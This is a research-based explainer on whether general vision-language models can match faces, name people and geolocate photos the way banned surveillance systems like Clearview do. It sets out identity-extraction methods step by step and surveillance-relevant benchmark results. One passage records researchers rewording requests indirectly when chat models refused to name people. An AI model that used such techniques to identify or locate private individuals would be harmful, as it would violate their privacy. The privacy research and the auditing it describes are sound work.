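# When general vision-language models can do what banned surveillance systems do

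## What did the law ban, and how does a general vision-language model differ?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Companies offer VLMs as general assistants that can describe a picture, read a receipt or explain a chart. The same models can also compare two faces, name some of the people in photographs, estimate where a picture was taken, and guess a person's age, job or religion. Regulators and lawmakers have acted against purpose-built systems that do some of these things. Their best-known target is Clearview AI, a US company that sells a face search engine to police forces, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans several kinds of biometric surveillance. Some of the rules restrict how someone gathers or stores data (collection rules), and others restrict what a system does, regardless of the data used to build it (use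 rules). It is unclear whether either kind covers a general model that learned similar abilities from ordinary captioned pictures on the web. Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or try to erase the ability from it.

A face search engine and a VLM return different results for the same photograph of a stranger, such as a woman waiting at a tram stop with a shop behind her. The search engine uses only her face. It returns photographs of similar faces with links to the web pages they came from, and one link may lead to a staff page or social media profile that gives her name. The VLM returns text and no matching photographs. It probably cannot name her unless she is well known, but it may recognise the city from the tram and the lettering on the shop, and it may guess her age and occupation.

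### How a face search engine works

Clearview's system is the best documented of its kind because regulators in several countries have investigated it and ruled against the company. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reported that the company was still contesting its UK fine in October 2026. The most detailed account is in a lower UK tribunal's findings of fact, which the Upper Tribunal quotes at length in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

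The process starts with scraping, the automatic copying of material from web pages. Clearview's crawlers visit public pages and copy the images they find, whether or not they show a face. With each image they copy only its web address, any accompanying text such as a title, and, if the image comes from a social media profile, the name and description on that profile. A decision by the French data protection authority (CNIL), *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), lists social networks, employers' websites, blogs and online videos among the sources, and notes that the company applied no filter to leave out children. This is untargeted scraping because the crawlers collect as many images as they can, without looking for a particular person or group.

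Clearview then runs a face detector on the collected images and discards those without faces. For each remaining face, a neural network computes a vector, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. The list has 512 numbers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Similar faces get nearby coordinates. The UK tribunal found that the algorithm concentrates on what makes one person distinctive across different pictures, so family members do not cluster together much. Clearview links each vector to its picture and source link, and indexes the vectors by storing neighbouring ones close together, which speeds up later searches. The Canadian investigators put the collection at over three billion images. By October 2022 it held more than 20 billion, and the tribunal heard an estimate that it was growing by 75 million a day.

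A client searches by uploading a photograph. The system computes a vector for the face in it, compares that vector with the stored ones, and returns up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. If no stored face is similar enough, the client gets no results. The system doesn't give a confidence percentage or decide whether two pictures show the same person. The client has to judge that, usually by following a result's link and reading the page.

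Clearview told the Canadian investigators that it held no names or addresses for the people in its database. That seems to conflict with the UK finding that its scrapers save the names on social media profiles. Still, the engine itself finds pictures, and most of the identifying information comes from the web pages where they appeared. It doesn't index objects other than faces, and it can place a photograph on a map only if the file still contains the location the camera recorded. Uploading a photograph to a website usually removes that data. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that 2% of its images still had it.

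### How a vision-language model works

Most VLMs join two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, and a large language model, which produces text. Many of the encoders follow CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. The training task was a matching exercise. The researchers took a batch of $N$ pairs (they used 32,768), and one network computed a vector $I_i$ for each image while a second computed a vector $T_j$ for each text. Both kinds of vector have length one, so their product measures how closely they point the same way. With $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, I_i \cdot T_j$, where $t$ is a scaling factor that training also sets, the quantity to minimise is

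$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term shrinks as the model gets better at picking the right text for each image from the batch, and the second shrinks as it gets better at picking the right image for each text. This training uses no hand-labeled data.

The next job is to connect such an encoder to a language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how this works in an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and alter. The encoder turns the picture into a grid of features. A small connecting network merges each two-by-two block of features into one "visual token", a vector of the same kind that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model then receives the visual tokens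 together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time. In the notation of Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, slightly shortened, the probability of an answer $y$ given visual tokens $v$ and a question $x$ is

$$P(y \mid v, x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

which is how an ordinary language model works, except that some of the input is now visual.

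The Qwen Team started with an existing encoder and language model. They first trained only the network connecting the two, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, collections of visual knowledge and pictures of text. They then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens, another trillion with longer inputs, and a final 100 billion with very long ones. Finally, they used worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to shape how the model responds. Other developers use much the same method, though Shapourian and colleagues note growing interest in "native" models that drop the separate image encoder and process pictures and text in a single network from early on.

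Training produces a set of weights, 235 billion of them in the largest Qwen3-VL. The developer may keep the training pictures, but the model does not look them up when it answers. Any information it has about a person or place is spread through the weights, and there is no index of faces from which someone could delete an entry.

### Why captions teach names, places and traits

People who post pictures often write about who is in them and where they were taken. Suppose a caption names an actor at a film festival in Cannes. Thousands of other captions in the batch may also fit a picture of a man in a dinner jacket. The model can pick the right one most reliably by connecting his face with his name, or the seafront behind him with the town, and the matching task rewards any such connection. Captions that mention a nurse, a bride or a religious festival likewise lead the model to connect what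 people look like in pictures with their occupations and other traits.

Radford and colleagues tested the first of these effects. They gave CLIP photographs of celebrities and a list of names, and took the name whose vector was nearest to the picture's. The best version was right 59.2% of the time with 100 names to choose from, where guessing would give about 1%, and 43.3% of the time with 1,000 names. They had not trained it on any face recognition dataset, and they list geo-localisation among the other tasks it learned during training. They acknowledged that it performed well below the commercial celebrity recognition of the day, and saw little reason to prefer it for face recognition while specialised systems existed. They were more concerned that it needed no task-specific training data, which could let less skilled people carry out niche kinds of surveillance. They also expected models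 to need fewer and fewer pictures to link a face to a name as they improved. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) points out that CLIP also needs no extra training to sort people into groups, because users can write whatever categories they like in plain language.

An ability of this sort is often called emergent, meaning that the developer did not train for it specifically and it appeared as a by-product of general training. The word suits the recognition of famous people and places less well than the recognition of obscure ones, to the extent that models can recognise those. To assemble CLIP's data, Radford and colleagues searched for texts containing any of 500,000 terms, including the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, which must have brought in many famous people and places. The Qwen Team went further and built a dataset of well-defined entities, including landmarks, in which prominent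 entities appear more often. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-VL*, advertises that the model recognises celebrities.

The raw materials differ less than the finished systems do. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, a public research dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs for training models like CLIP. Its curators extracted image addresses and the accompanying text from web snapshots taken from 2014 to 2022. They released a table listing each image's address, its text, and details such as its size and a digital fingerprint of the file. Clearview's scrapers record all of these too. CommonPool's curators took steps to protect people's privacy, and they did not distribute the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to scrape the web again to get them. A larger difference is that Clearview discards everything but the faces and builds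 an index linking each face to its source, whereas a VLM developer keeps images of all kinds and trains a model on them.

The finished products may become more similar. Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* in September 2026 that Clearview was testing a tool that starts with a face match, then searches for the person's possible employers, addresses, associates and online accounts.

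### Which of these abilities the EU bans

Everyday talk of "facial recognition" runs together several tasks that the law and the research keep apart:

- Face verification is deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It is a one-to-one comparison, and it needs no database.
- Face identification is finding out who a pictured person is. A search engine does it by comparing one face with many known ones; a VLM can do it only by recalling a name, unless someone supplies it with pictures to compare.
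- Image geolocation is inferring where a photograph was taken from what it shows. VLMs can do this even when the file contains no GPS data, as Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* demonstrates.
- Biometric categorisation is assigning people to groups, such as race or sexual orientation, from bodily data such as the face.

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the practices that the EU prohibits altogether. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, sets out the original eight, which have applied since February 2025. Four of them matter here, and each has conditions and exceptions that a single sentence leaves out:

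- No one may market or use an AI system that builds or expands a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage.
- No one may market or use a biometric categorisation system that infers an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
- No one may market or use an AI system to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
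- Police may not use live remote biometric identification, such as street cameras that pick out faces from a watchlist, in publicly accessible places, outside narrow exceptions.

Article 5 does not ban geolocation, although an AI system that works out a stranger's street from the view through a window may raise problems under other laws. Nor does it ban plain verification. Naming someone from a holiday snapshot is a less clear case. It resembles what Clearview's clients do, but the first ban concerns building the database and the last concerns live identification by police. "Banned systems" is therefore a fair label for scraped face databases and sensitive categorisation, but it fits emotion recognition only in certain settings and does not fit geolocation.

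The ban on face scraping is the clearest collection rule of the four. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* observes that it targets the steps before facial recognition and leaves recognition itself to a different provision. This approach suits face search engines, which need a deliberately built index of billions of scraped faces and their source links. A collection rule works when an ability depends on a distinct act of collection like this one. VLM developers also scrape on a vast scale, but they gather captioned faces in the same crawl as other captioned images, and a model can learn to recognise people without any separate step devoted to them. A rule against gathering faces would therefore have to restrict the crawl as a whole.

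## Can a general model recognise a person's face?

A VLM may be good at face verification, or matching, and bad at putting names to faces. Matching means comparing two photographs, which the model can do without knowing who is in them. To name someone from a single photograph, it must have learned their name in training. A model could therefore confirm that a woman photographed at a tram stop also appears in a picture from a party without being able to name her.

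### Matching two photographs

Researchers test matching on a long list of photograph pairs, usually half of the same person and half of different people. The system scores each pair for similarity, and the tester sets a threshold $\tau$ that a pair has to reach to count as a match. Two rates describe the outcome:

$$\mathrm{TMR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{same-person pairs scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

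$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{different-person pairs scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

TMR is the true match rate and FMR is the false match rate. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true match rate means little without the false match rate at the same threshold. The two rates are equal for a system that guesses at random.

General models can match faces very well when the pairs of photographs are easy. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, tested 41 models without further training on faces. OpenCLIP-H/14, an open reproduction of CLIP, did best on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with a true match rate of 96.77% at a false match rate of 1%. LFW draws on 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people and has 3,000 pairs showing the same person and 3,000 showing different people.

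That number came from the image encoder alone, not from a chatbot's answers. The researchers measured how similar the encoder's vectors for the two photographs were. Clearview's engine also compares vectors, but from a network built for faces. Encoders trained on captions did much better than encoders trained without them. The CLIP models scored between 84% and 92% on LFW, while DINOv2, which is trained on pictures without any text, scored at most 31%, and SAM, which is trained to outline objects, scored 5% to 6%. These models differ in other ways too, but the results fit the idea that captions teach a network to tell people apart. Captions don't guarantee a high score, though, since the encoder of InternVL3, a newer VLM, scored only 37% to 48%.

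Most people use a VLM by typing questions, without working with its vectors. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested this kind of use by showing 27 open models pairs of face pictures and asking, yes or no, whether both were of the same person. They ran dedicated face recognition networks on the same pairs for comparison. The licences of the standard face datasets kept them from including commercial models, though Hassanpour and colleagues had already tried ChatGPT on face verification in a 2024 study.

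The table compares the best general model tested, Qwen2-VL-7B, with the best dedicated network and the OpenCLIP encoder. Random guessing would score about 1% in the encoder column and 50% in the other two, so the table shows how each system's score changes on harder pairs, but not which system is better overall.

| Test set | Photographs in each pair | OpenCLIP-H/14 encoder: TMR at 1% FMR | Qwen2-VL-7B: correct answers | Dedicated network: correct answers |
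|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary web photographs | 96.77% | 93.28% | 99.83% |
| CFP-FF | Both from the front | 83.03% | 93.11% | 99.99% |
| CFP-FP | One from the front, one in profile | 64.71% | 86.93% | 98.27% |
| CPLFW | Large differences in pose | 35.67% | 75.28% | 92.08% |
| AgeDB-30 | About 30 years apart | 20.83% | 66.03% | 98.28% |

Across these five sets and a sixth with smaller age gaps, Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 81.10% and the dedicated network 97.31%, so the general model was wrong about seven times as often. Nearly half of the 27 models averaged under 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did better, but only up to a point. InternVL3 averaged 61.65% with 1 billion parameters, 72.10% with 8 billion and 72.55% with 38 billion. The 32-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion one.

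LLaVA-1.5-7B appears in both studies with very different results. Its encoder had a true match rate of 91.73% on LFW, but the complete model answered exactly 50% of the LFW questions correctly, which is what it would score by giving the same answer every time. The encoder had captured the information, but the chat model did not use it. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, found a milder version of this problem in newer models. They asked models to pick which of four faces matched a reference face. With unfamiliar faces, Qwen3-VL-2B chose correctly 41.1% of the time. When the researchers instead compared the model's internal vectors for the faces, the best match was correct 70.8% of the time. Extra training on similar matching tasks narrowed the gap. Poor answers from a chat model are therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability, particularly if it is an open-weight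 model that anyone can train further.

Tests from 2026 still show general models well behind face recognition systems. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine open models for similarity scores from 0 to 100, so that they could set thresholds as they would for a face recognition system. One of their tests, IJB-C, compares two sets of pictures, each averaging about 20 photographs and video frames. They scored every pairing across the two sets and took the mean. Qwen2-VL-7B, the best general model, found 93.4% of true matches at a false match rate of 10%, 60.4% at 1% and 25.9% at 0.1%. On a harder test with only three or four pictures per set, it found 13.0% at a false match rate of 10%, hardly better than chance. This is partly because the models give coarse scores, with one of the nine using only two different numbers.

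Commercial models may be better. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on face pairs. It answered all of them and was right 90.0% of the time, while three small open models scored between 69.5% and 75.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fast, cheap model from 2025, and the open models in these studies are mostly small and of similar age or older, so the results are probably a minimum for what general models can do now.

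Accuracy also varies between groups of people. Gemini was right for 80.1% of the pairs showing Asian women and 94.5% of those showing Black women or white men. Elobaid used only 120 samples per group, but the 14-point gap is probably real. Öztürk and colleagues found no stable pattern across tests. Five of eight models made the most errors on white faces in IJB-C, while all eight made the most errors on African faces in the harder test. Someone relying on such a model would struggle to predict whom it was likely to confuse with someone else.

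### From matching to searching

A false match rate of 1% sounds low, and for checking one photograph against another it may be good enough. A search compares one photograph with every face in a gallery, the collection of known faces, and each comparison is another chance of error. If the gallery holds $N$ other people and the false match rate is $f$, the expected number of false matches is

$$N \times f = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10{,}000$$

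for a gallery of a million faces. Even if the right person is in the gallery and clears the threshold, the searcher gets one correct result among about 10,000 wrong ones. If the right person isn't there, all of the results are wrong. To expect only one false match, the searcher would need a false match rate of one in a million. With the 20 billion images that Clearview held in 2022, a rate of 1% would mean 200 million false matches.

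It helps to sort the results by similarity, as Clearview's engine does. A clear frontal photo of the right person may well rank near the top. But the general encoders lose most of their accuracy when the pose changes or the person has aged, and thousands of strangers could then rank above the right face.

Searching with chat models would also be very slow. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a top-end Nvidia chip to run 10,000 IJB-C comparisons through each model, or nearly three minutes for each comparison of two sets of pictures. Comparing vectors takes far less time, because the searcher computes each one once and can then quickly compare it with millions of others. Anyone who wanted to search at scale would therefore use an encoder and store the vectors of many faces, building a database much like Clearview's.

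Matching is more useful in a small group. An employer could compare a photograph of a protester with portraits of 200 staff without a face search engine. At a false match rate of 1%, the employer would expect two false matches and could check them by eye. At 10%, which is closer to the rate for chat models on difficult pictures, there would be 20.

### Recalling a name

A model can recall a name only if something in training connected it with the face, so the first studies of naming asked who was in the training data. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, devised a test for this, now usually called identity membership inference. The tester starts with a person's real name and some photographs of them, and adds the real name to a list of decoys, for a total of 1,000 names. For each photograph $x_m$ and caption template $p_n$, such as "a photo of" followed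 by a name, CLIP picks the best-fitting name $z$:

$$\hat{z}_{m,n} = \arg\max_{z}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(x_m,\ p_n(z)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the image-text similarity used in CLIP's training. For each template, the answer is the name chosen for the most photographs. The researchers used 21 templates and up to 30 photographs. If the real name won for even one template, they concluded that the person's captioned pictures were in the training data. They reasoned that a model that had not been trained on pictures of the person paired with their name would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right name for any one photograph.

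One test used models trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs. Of the 152 actors tested, 144 appeared in the set's captions, each fewer than 300 times, and eight did not. The method correctly identified more than 69% of the 144 as present in the training data and wrongly flagged none of the eight.

Eight people are too few to support a claim about false alarms. In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, presented at the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, Webster and Furon repeated the test with about 7,000 people who appeared in a larger LAION dataset and about 1,000 who did not. They still found the effect, but it was weaker than the first results suggested. When they allowed false alarms for 1% of the people who did not appear, the original method detected between 45% and 55% of those who did, depending on the model. When they allowed 0.25%, it detected 14% to 21%.

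Identity inference is a useful audit, and Hintersdorf and colleagues hoped that people would use it to find out whether a company had trained on their pictures. It tells a stranger little, because whoever runs it already has the name. Webster and Furon's main contribution was to drop that requirement. Their method, identity extraction, starts from photographs alone and works as follows:

1. The researchers gather photographs of an unidentified person. They used VGGFace2, a dataset of about 8,000 people.
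2. They assemble a very long list of candidates, which combined the names in VGGFace2 with those of roughly a million living people who have English Wikipedia pages.
3. CLIP scores the candidates against the photographs, and the researchers count how often each name wins.
4. They accept the leading name only if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the frequencies of the top two names, they require $f_1/f_2 > \tau$. Otherwise the method returns no name.

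The last step matters because wrong answers tended to occur when several names had similar counts, often names of people who shared a first or last name. Raising $\tau$ produces fewer names and fewer mistakes. With the most susceptible of seven CLIP-type models, the method named 32.5% of the people at a precision of 99.5% (one wrong name in 200). Allowing one wrong name in 20 raised the share to 47.4%.

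Those figures rely on several hundred photographs of each person. With ten photographs, the share of people named at the stricter level fell to 18.7%. The other six models named between 0.65% and 23% of people at that level even with all the photographs, and Webster and Furon found no clear link between this share and model size. Two models with similar general abilities can therefore differ greatly in how many people they can name.

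Webster and Furon also tested chat models, which need no list of candidates. They gave each model a single photograph of each of 4,000 people and asked for about ten possible names, wording the request indirectly if a model declined a plain one. The right name was among the guesses for 52.5% of people with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 33.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 22.8% with Qwen2-72B and 8.4% with Pixtral-12B. These figures overstate how many people each model could identify, because a user would not know which of the ten names to believe. When the researchers used CLIP to filter out bad guesses, GPT-4o's share fell to 22.3% at a precision of 95%. A user could do the same filtering by hand by looking up the ten names and comparing pictures of those people with the original photograph.

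The choice of candidates strongly affects any naming score. *FaceXBench* (2025), a set of face questions for VLMs, asks the model to pick a celebrity's name from four options, so blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026), the proposed method picked the right name through CLIP 61.0% of the time from 500 candidates and 49.5% of the time from 4,000. Accuracy fell proportionally much less than chance, which dropped from 0.2% to 0.025%.

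The researchers in that study gave CLIP a vector from a dedicated face recognition network instead of a photograph. They first converted the vector to CLIP's coordinates with a linear transformation, which multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers. CLIP then chose the closest name. The success rate depended heavily on which face network had produced the vector. With 500 candidates, it was 16.7% for vectors from another network. Still, the result suggests that a stolen database of face vectors, with no names or pictures attached, could reveal the identities of people a general model can name.

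### How much fame it takes

Hintersdorf and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how often a person has to appear in the training data. They added captioned pictures of 100 actors to a dataset of 2.8 million pairs and trained 18 CLIP models on it from scratch. Depending on the model, the data included 75, 50, 25, 10, 5 or 1 pictures of each actor. With 75 pictures, identity inference detected more than 95% of the actors. It still detected about two in three in one model trained with ten pictures of each actor, and 24.9% in one trained with a single picture of each.

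A single picture matters less in a larger dataset, but size offers less protection than one might expect. LAION-400M is about 140 times as large as the dataset in that experiment, yet the largest LAION model exposed three in five people who had only 25 to 50 pictures in it. If exposure depended only on a person's share of the data, someone would need about 1,400 pictures in LAION to be as exposed as an actor with ten in the smaller dataset. Part of the reason is probably that the LAION models were more capable in general. Among the LAION models, the larger ones also exposed more people than the smaller ones.

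More famous people generally have more captioned pictures online, and the most famous have far more than everyone else. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* searched CommonPool's captions, and the text visible in its images, for the names of about 48,000 well-known living people and found 45,829 of them. Donald Trump's name came up more than twice as often as anyone else's. Most of the mentions were of actors, athletes, musicians and politicians.

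Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, measured the effect of fame in the opposite direction, from name to face. They gave four image generators the names of 1,269 people with English Wikipedia pages and compared the resulting faces with real photographs. The more famous the person, as measured by page views, the closer the likeness tended to be, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the generator. For comparison, they invented similar-looking names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Among the least famous tenth of the real people, a test that looks for signs of a memorised face could hardly tell the real names from the invented ones, as the generators had made up plausible faces for both. Even the people in that tenth have Wikipedia pages, which most people do not.

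Findings about image generators may not carry over to VLMs, because a model that cannot draw someone may still be able to pick their name from a list. The moderate correlations also leave plenty of room for other influences, such as the developer's choice of data. When Shahgir and colleagues checked which celebrities several VLMs could name, InternVL3.5 failed on most of them, while the Qwen3-VL models recognised enough of them for a test. This may be partly because the Qwen Team built a training set in which prominent entities appear more often. The models also recognised East Asian male celebrities more consistently than African male ones, so equally famous people are not equally likely to be recognised.

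### Are these tests really about faces?

Most face benchmarks consist of celebrity photographs taken from the web, and so does much of the training data. This overlap is a serious problem for tests of matching, because a model that recognises the same actor in two pictures can answer "yes" without comparing the faces, which wouldn't work with strangers. It isn't a problem for tests of naming, which are meant to find out whom the model learned about in training.

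Shahgir and colleagues measured how much the shortcut helps. They built one set of pictures of celebrities that each model could name, and another of AI-generated faces of people who do not exist. They then used an image generator to make four new pictures of each person in different poses and surroundings, so the exact pictures could not have been in the training data. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models could not tell them apart by sex or ethnicity. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the right face out of four 83.9% of the time for celebrities and 65.7% for the generated people. The smaller Qwen3-VL-2B scored 77.1% and 41.1%. Guessing would give 25%.

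Familiarity inflates the published matching scores, by a lot in small models and less in large ones. But models can still match strangers. A score of 65.7% with four choices is far above the 25% expected by chance, and the score rose quickly with model size.

Researchers can check whether a benchmark face is familiar to a model before relying on it. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026), a study of age estimation, describes a simple method. If a photograph comes with a name, the researchers ask the model who the person is and accept small differences in spelling. If it has no name, they ask the same question, then ask in a new conversation whether the person is the one the model named. This second check is weaker because a model may confirm its own mistake, though all ten answers the researchers checked by hand were correct. Benchmarks that reported scores separately for familiar and unfamiliar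 faces would show the risk to ordinary people much better.

A second objection is that the model may be guessing from something other than the face, such as a football shirt, a lectern or a name badge. Names also hint at sex and ethnicity, so if only one name on a short list of options fits the person in the picture, a model can choose it without recognising anyone. The earlier identity inference test had drawn mostly on FaceScrub, a dataset of about 500 actors, only 46 of whom were not white. When Webster and Furon ran the same test on their own more varied set of people, they suspected that such guesses were causing some of the false alarms. They made these guesses less likely to succeed by using a much longer and more varied list of names.

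They also altered the photographs. The originals were already cropped to a small area around the head, which removes most clothing and scenery. The researchers then either cropped them further, to the face alone, or kept the original crop and heavily blurred the face. The figures below are the shares of people whom the method named at a precision of 95%:

| Model | Original | Face only | Face blurred |
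|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14, trained on unblurred faces | 44.78% | 25.91% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14, trained on blurred faces | 36.25% | 2.11% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16, trained on blurred faces | 6.14% | 6.14% | 0.51% |

When the face was blurred, the models could name almost no one, so the hair and background were not enough by themselves. The ViT-G-14 model could still name a quarter of the people from the face alone. The ViT-L-14 model named more than a third of the people from the original pictures, even though its training data came from DataComp, whose developers had blurred faces to protect privacy. Its score fell sharply when only the face remained, which suggests that it had learned to combine what was left of the blurred faces with the features around them. Webster and Furon concluded that the blurring had probably been too weak. For a developer who wants to keep faces out of a model, the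 strength of the blur matters, and someone should test the finished model.

These experiments used pictures that showed no more than a person's head and shoulders. Everyday photographs contain many more clues that a VLM can use. For example, it can identify someone from a name printed on their shirt, even if it has never learned their face. This is a privacy risk, but it isn't face recognition, and removing faces from the training data would not reduce it.

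### Who is exposed

Well-known people with many captioned photographs online are at the greatest risk of being named. A capable model can often suggest the right name from one picture, although it may also suggest wrong ones. Many of these people already have little anonymity, but anonymity may still matter to a politician leaving a clinic or an actor at a support group.

A much larger group of less famous people, such as minor actors, local politicians, athletes in small sports and some academics, have perhaps a few dozen captioned pictures each online. The LAION results suggest that a model may well have learned to connect their names with their faces. It's much less clear that a stranger could get the model to name them. The success rates for people with few pictures come from tests in which the tester had 30 photographs and a list of 1,000 names that included the right one. A stranger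 with a single snapshot has neither, and GPT-4o's 52.5% comes from people famous enough to have hundreds of photographs each in a research dataset.

There is hardly any direct evidence about people who are not public figures. Hintersdorf and colleagues left them out because testing whether a model can name private people could itself violate their privacy. One experiment shows that a model can sometimes learn a name from a single picture of a person, but it used a small dataset and favourable conditions. On present evidence, a VLM is unlikely to name the woman at the tram stop from her face. If no one has posted her picture with her name, the model has had no chance to learn which name goes with her face. Clearview's engine needs only one picture of her on a public page, with her name anywhere on that page, so it can identify far more people than a VLM can from memory.

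Matching, by contrast, doesn't depend on fame. Anyone can be a target if the person asking already has a picture of them, whether from a staff page, a dating profile or a family album. The model will make mistakes, and more with unfamiliar faces, but a suspicious partner or employer may not realise or care. A VLM may also identify someone by linking scattered records, without remembering their face. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on invented people.

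## How precisely can a general model tell where a photograph was taken?

A VLM that cannot name a stranger may still be able to tell where she is standing. Recent general models often identify the city where an ordinary outdoor photograph was taken, and sometimes locate the camera to within a kilometre, but they seldom find the exact address. Accuracy varies widely with the kind of picture, but it doesn't depend on whether the person is famous, so this ability affects far more people than the ability to recall names.

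### How researchers measure accuracy

Researchers start with photographs whose coordinates they know, remove the location data from the files, and ask a model for the location. They then measure the distance $d_i$ between each guess and the true point along the Earth's surface. A common score is the share of the $M$ photographs for which the guess falls within $N$ kilometres:

$$\mathrm{Recall}@N=\frac{\text{number of photographs with } d_i\le N}{M}$$

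Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, call 1 km "street" level, 25 km "city" level and 200 km "regional" level. The "street" label overstates the precision, because a circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometres, which in a dense city can hold dozens of streets and tens of thousands of people.

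Other studies report a typical error, which can be a median or a mean. Suppose a model's guesses for five photographs miss by 0.5, 1, 3, 8 and 1,500 km. The median, or middle value, is 3 km, but the mean is 302.5 km because of the one 1,500 km miss. A low median with a high mean therefore indicates that a model usually gets close but sometimes misses badly.

Both averages usually leave out photographs for which the model gave no location, and this can be very misleading. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, measured a median error of only 0.40 km for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the lowest of any model they tested. But GPT-4o gave a usable answer for just 13% of the photographs, probably the easier ones. Counting all the photographs, it came within 564 m for 6% of them, about the same as untrained people. (The odd threshold comes from California's privacy law, which treats a location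 within 1,850 feet as "precise". Whether a guessed location counts as personal data is a separate legal question.)

### Which clues the models use

Luo and colleagues collected the clues that three models listed in answers that placed a photograph in the right metropolitan area, and sorted them into 102 categories. Common ones included architectural styles, vegetation, lighting, number plates, street signs and rubbish bins. However, a model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its answer. The researchers also asked for the clues before the address, which encourages a detective-style explanation regardless of how the model reached its guess.

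Changing the picture gives better evidence of which clues a model uses. OpenAI's o3 identified a church in Suzhou, China, from a photograph that showed its stainless-steel cross. When the researchers covered the cross, o3 could name only the city. In pictures with several good clues, covering one sometimes made little difference. These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how much each kind of clue matters on average.

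It is also possible to look for location information inside a model. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with probes, which are simple predictors trained to work out a photograph's location from a model's internal vectors. The score is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true location, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For models trained on both text and images, $R^2$ reached 0.8 on landmarks and streets, and it averaged above 0.4 in the larger models. Models trained on images alone mostly averaged below 0.3. Pictures of signs and text yielded some location information from the VLMs but not from the image-only models.

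This fits the idea that models learn about places as well as names from captions. As with faces, though, a model may hold information that it doesn't use in its answers.

### Social media pictures and street views

Grainge and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 25 VLMs and four sets of photographs. The work belongs to PRIV-LOC, a project on geolocation and privacy with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and a research council. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model by distance:

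| Test set | Photographs | Distance allowed | GPT-4.1's share within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTGeoChat | Pictures like those on social media | 1 km | 61.0% |
| Im2GPS | 237 varied outdoor pictures from Flickr | 1 km | 23.2% |
| Im2GPS3k | 3,000 more Flickr pictures | 1 km | 19.1% |
| OSV5 | 500 street views from around the world | 100 km | 11.6% |

The street-view result is even weaker than it looks, because the researchers allowed a distance 100 times as large. Privacy International's summary describes the 61% as street-level accuracy, which is the researchers' own label for guesses within 1 km. The model didn't necessarily find the right street in 61% of cases.

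The 61% figure may not reflect the risk for a typical social media post. About half of the GPTGeoChat pictures come from the United States, and about 85% contain text, such as a shop sign. Every model's score on this set is a whole percentage, which suggests that the researchers may have used only about 100 of its 1,000 pictures. If so, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, and GPT-4.1's one-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not show that it is more accurate.

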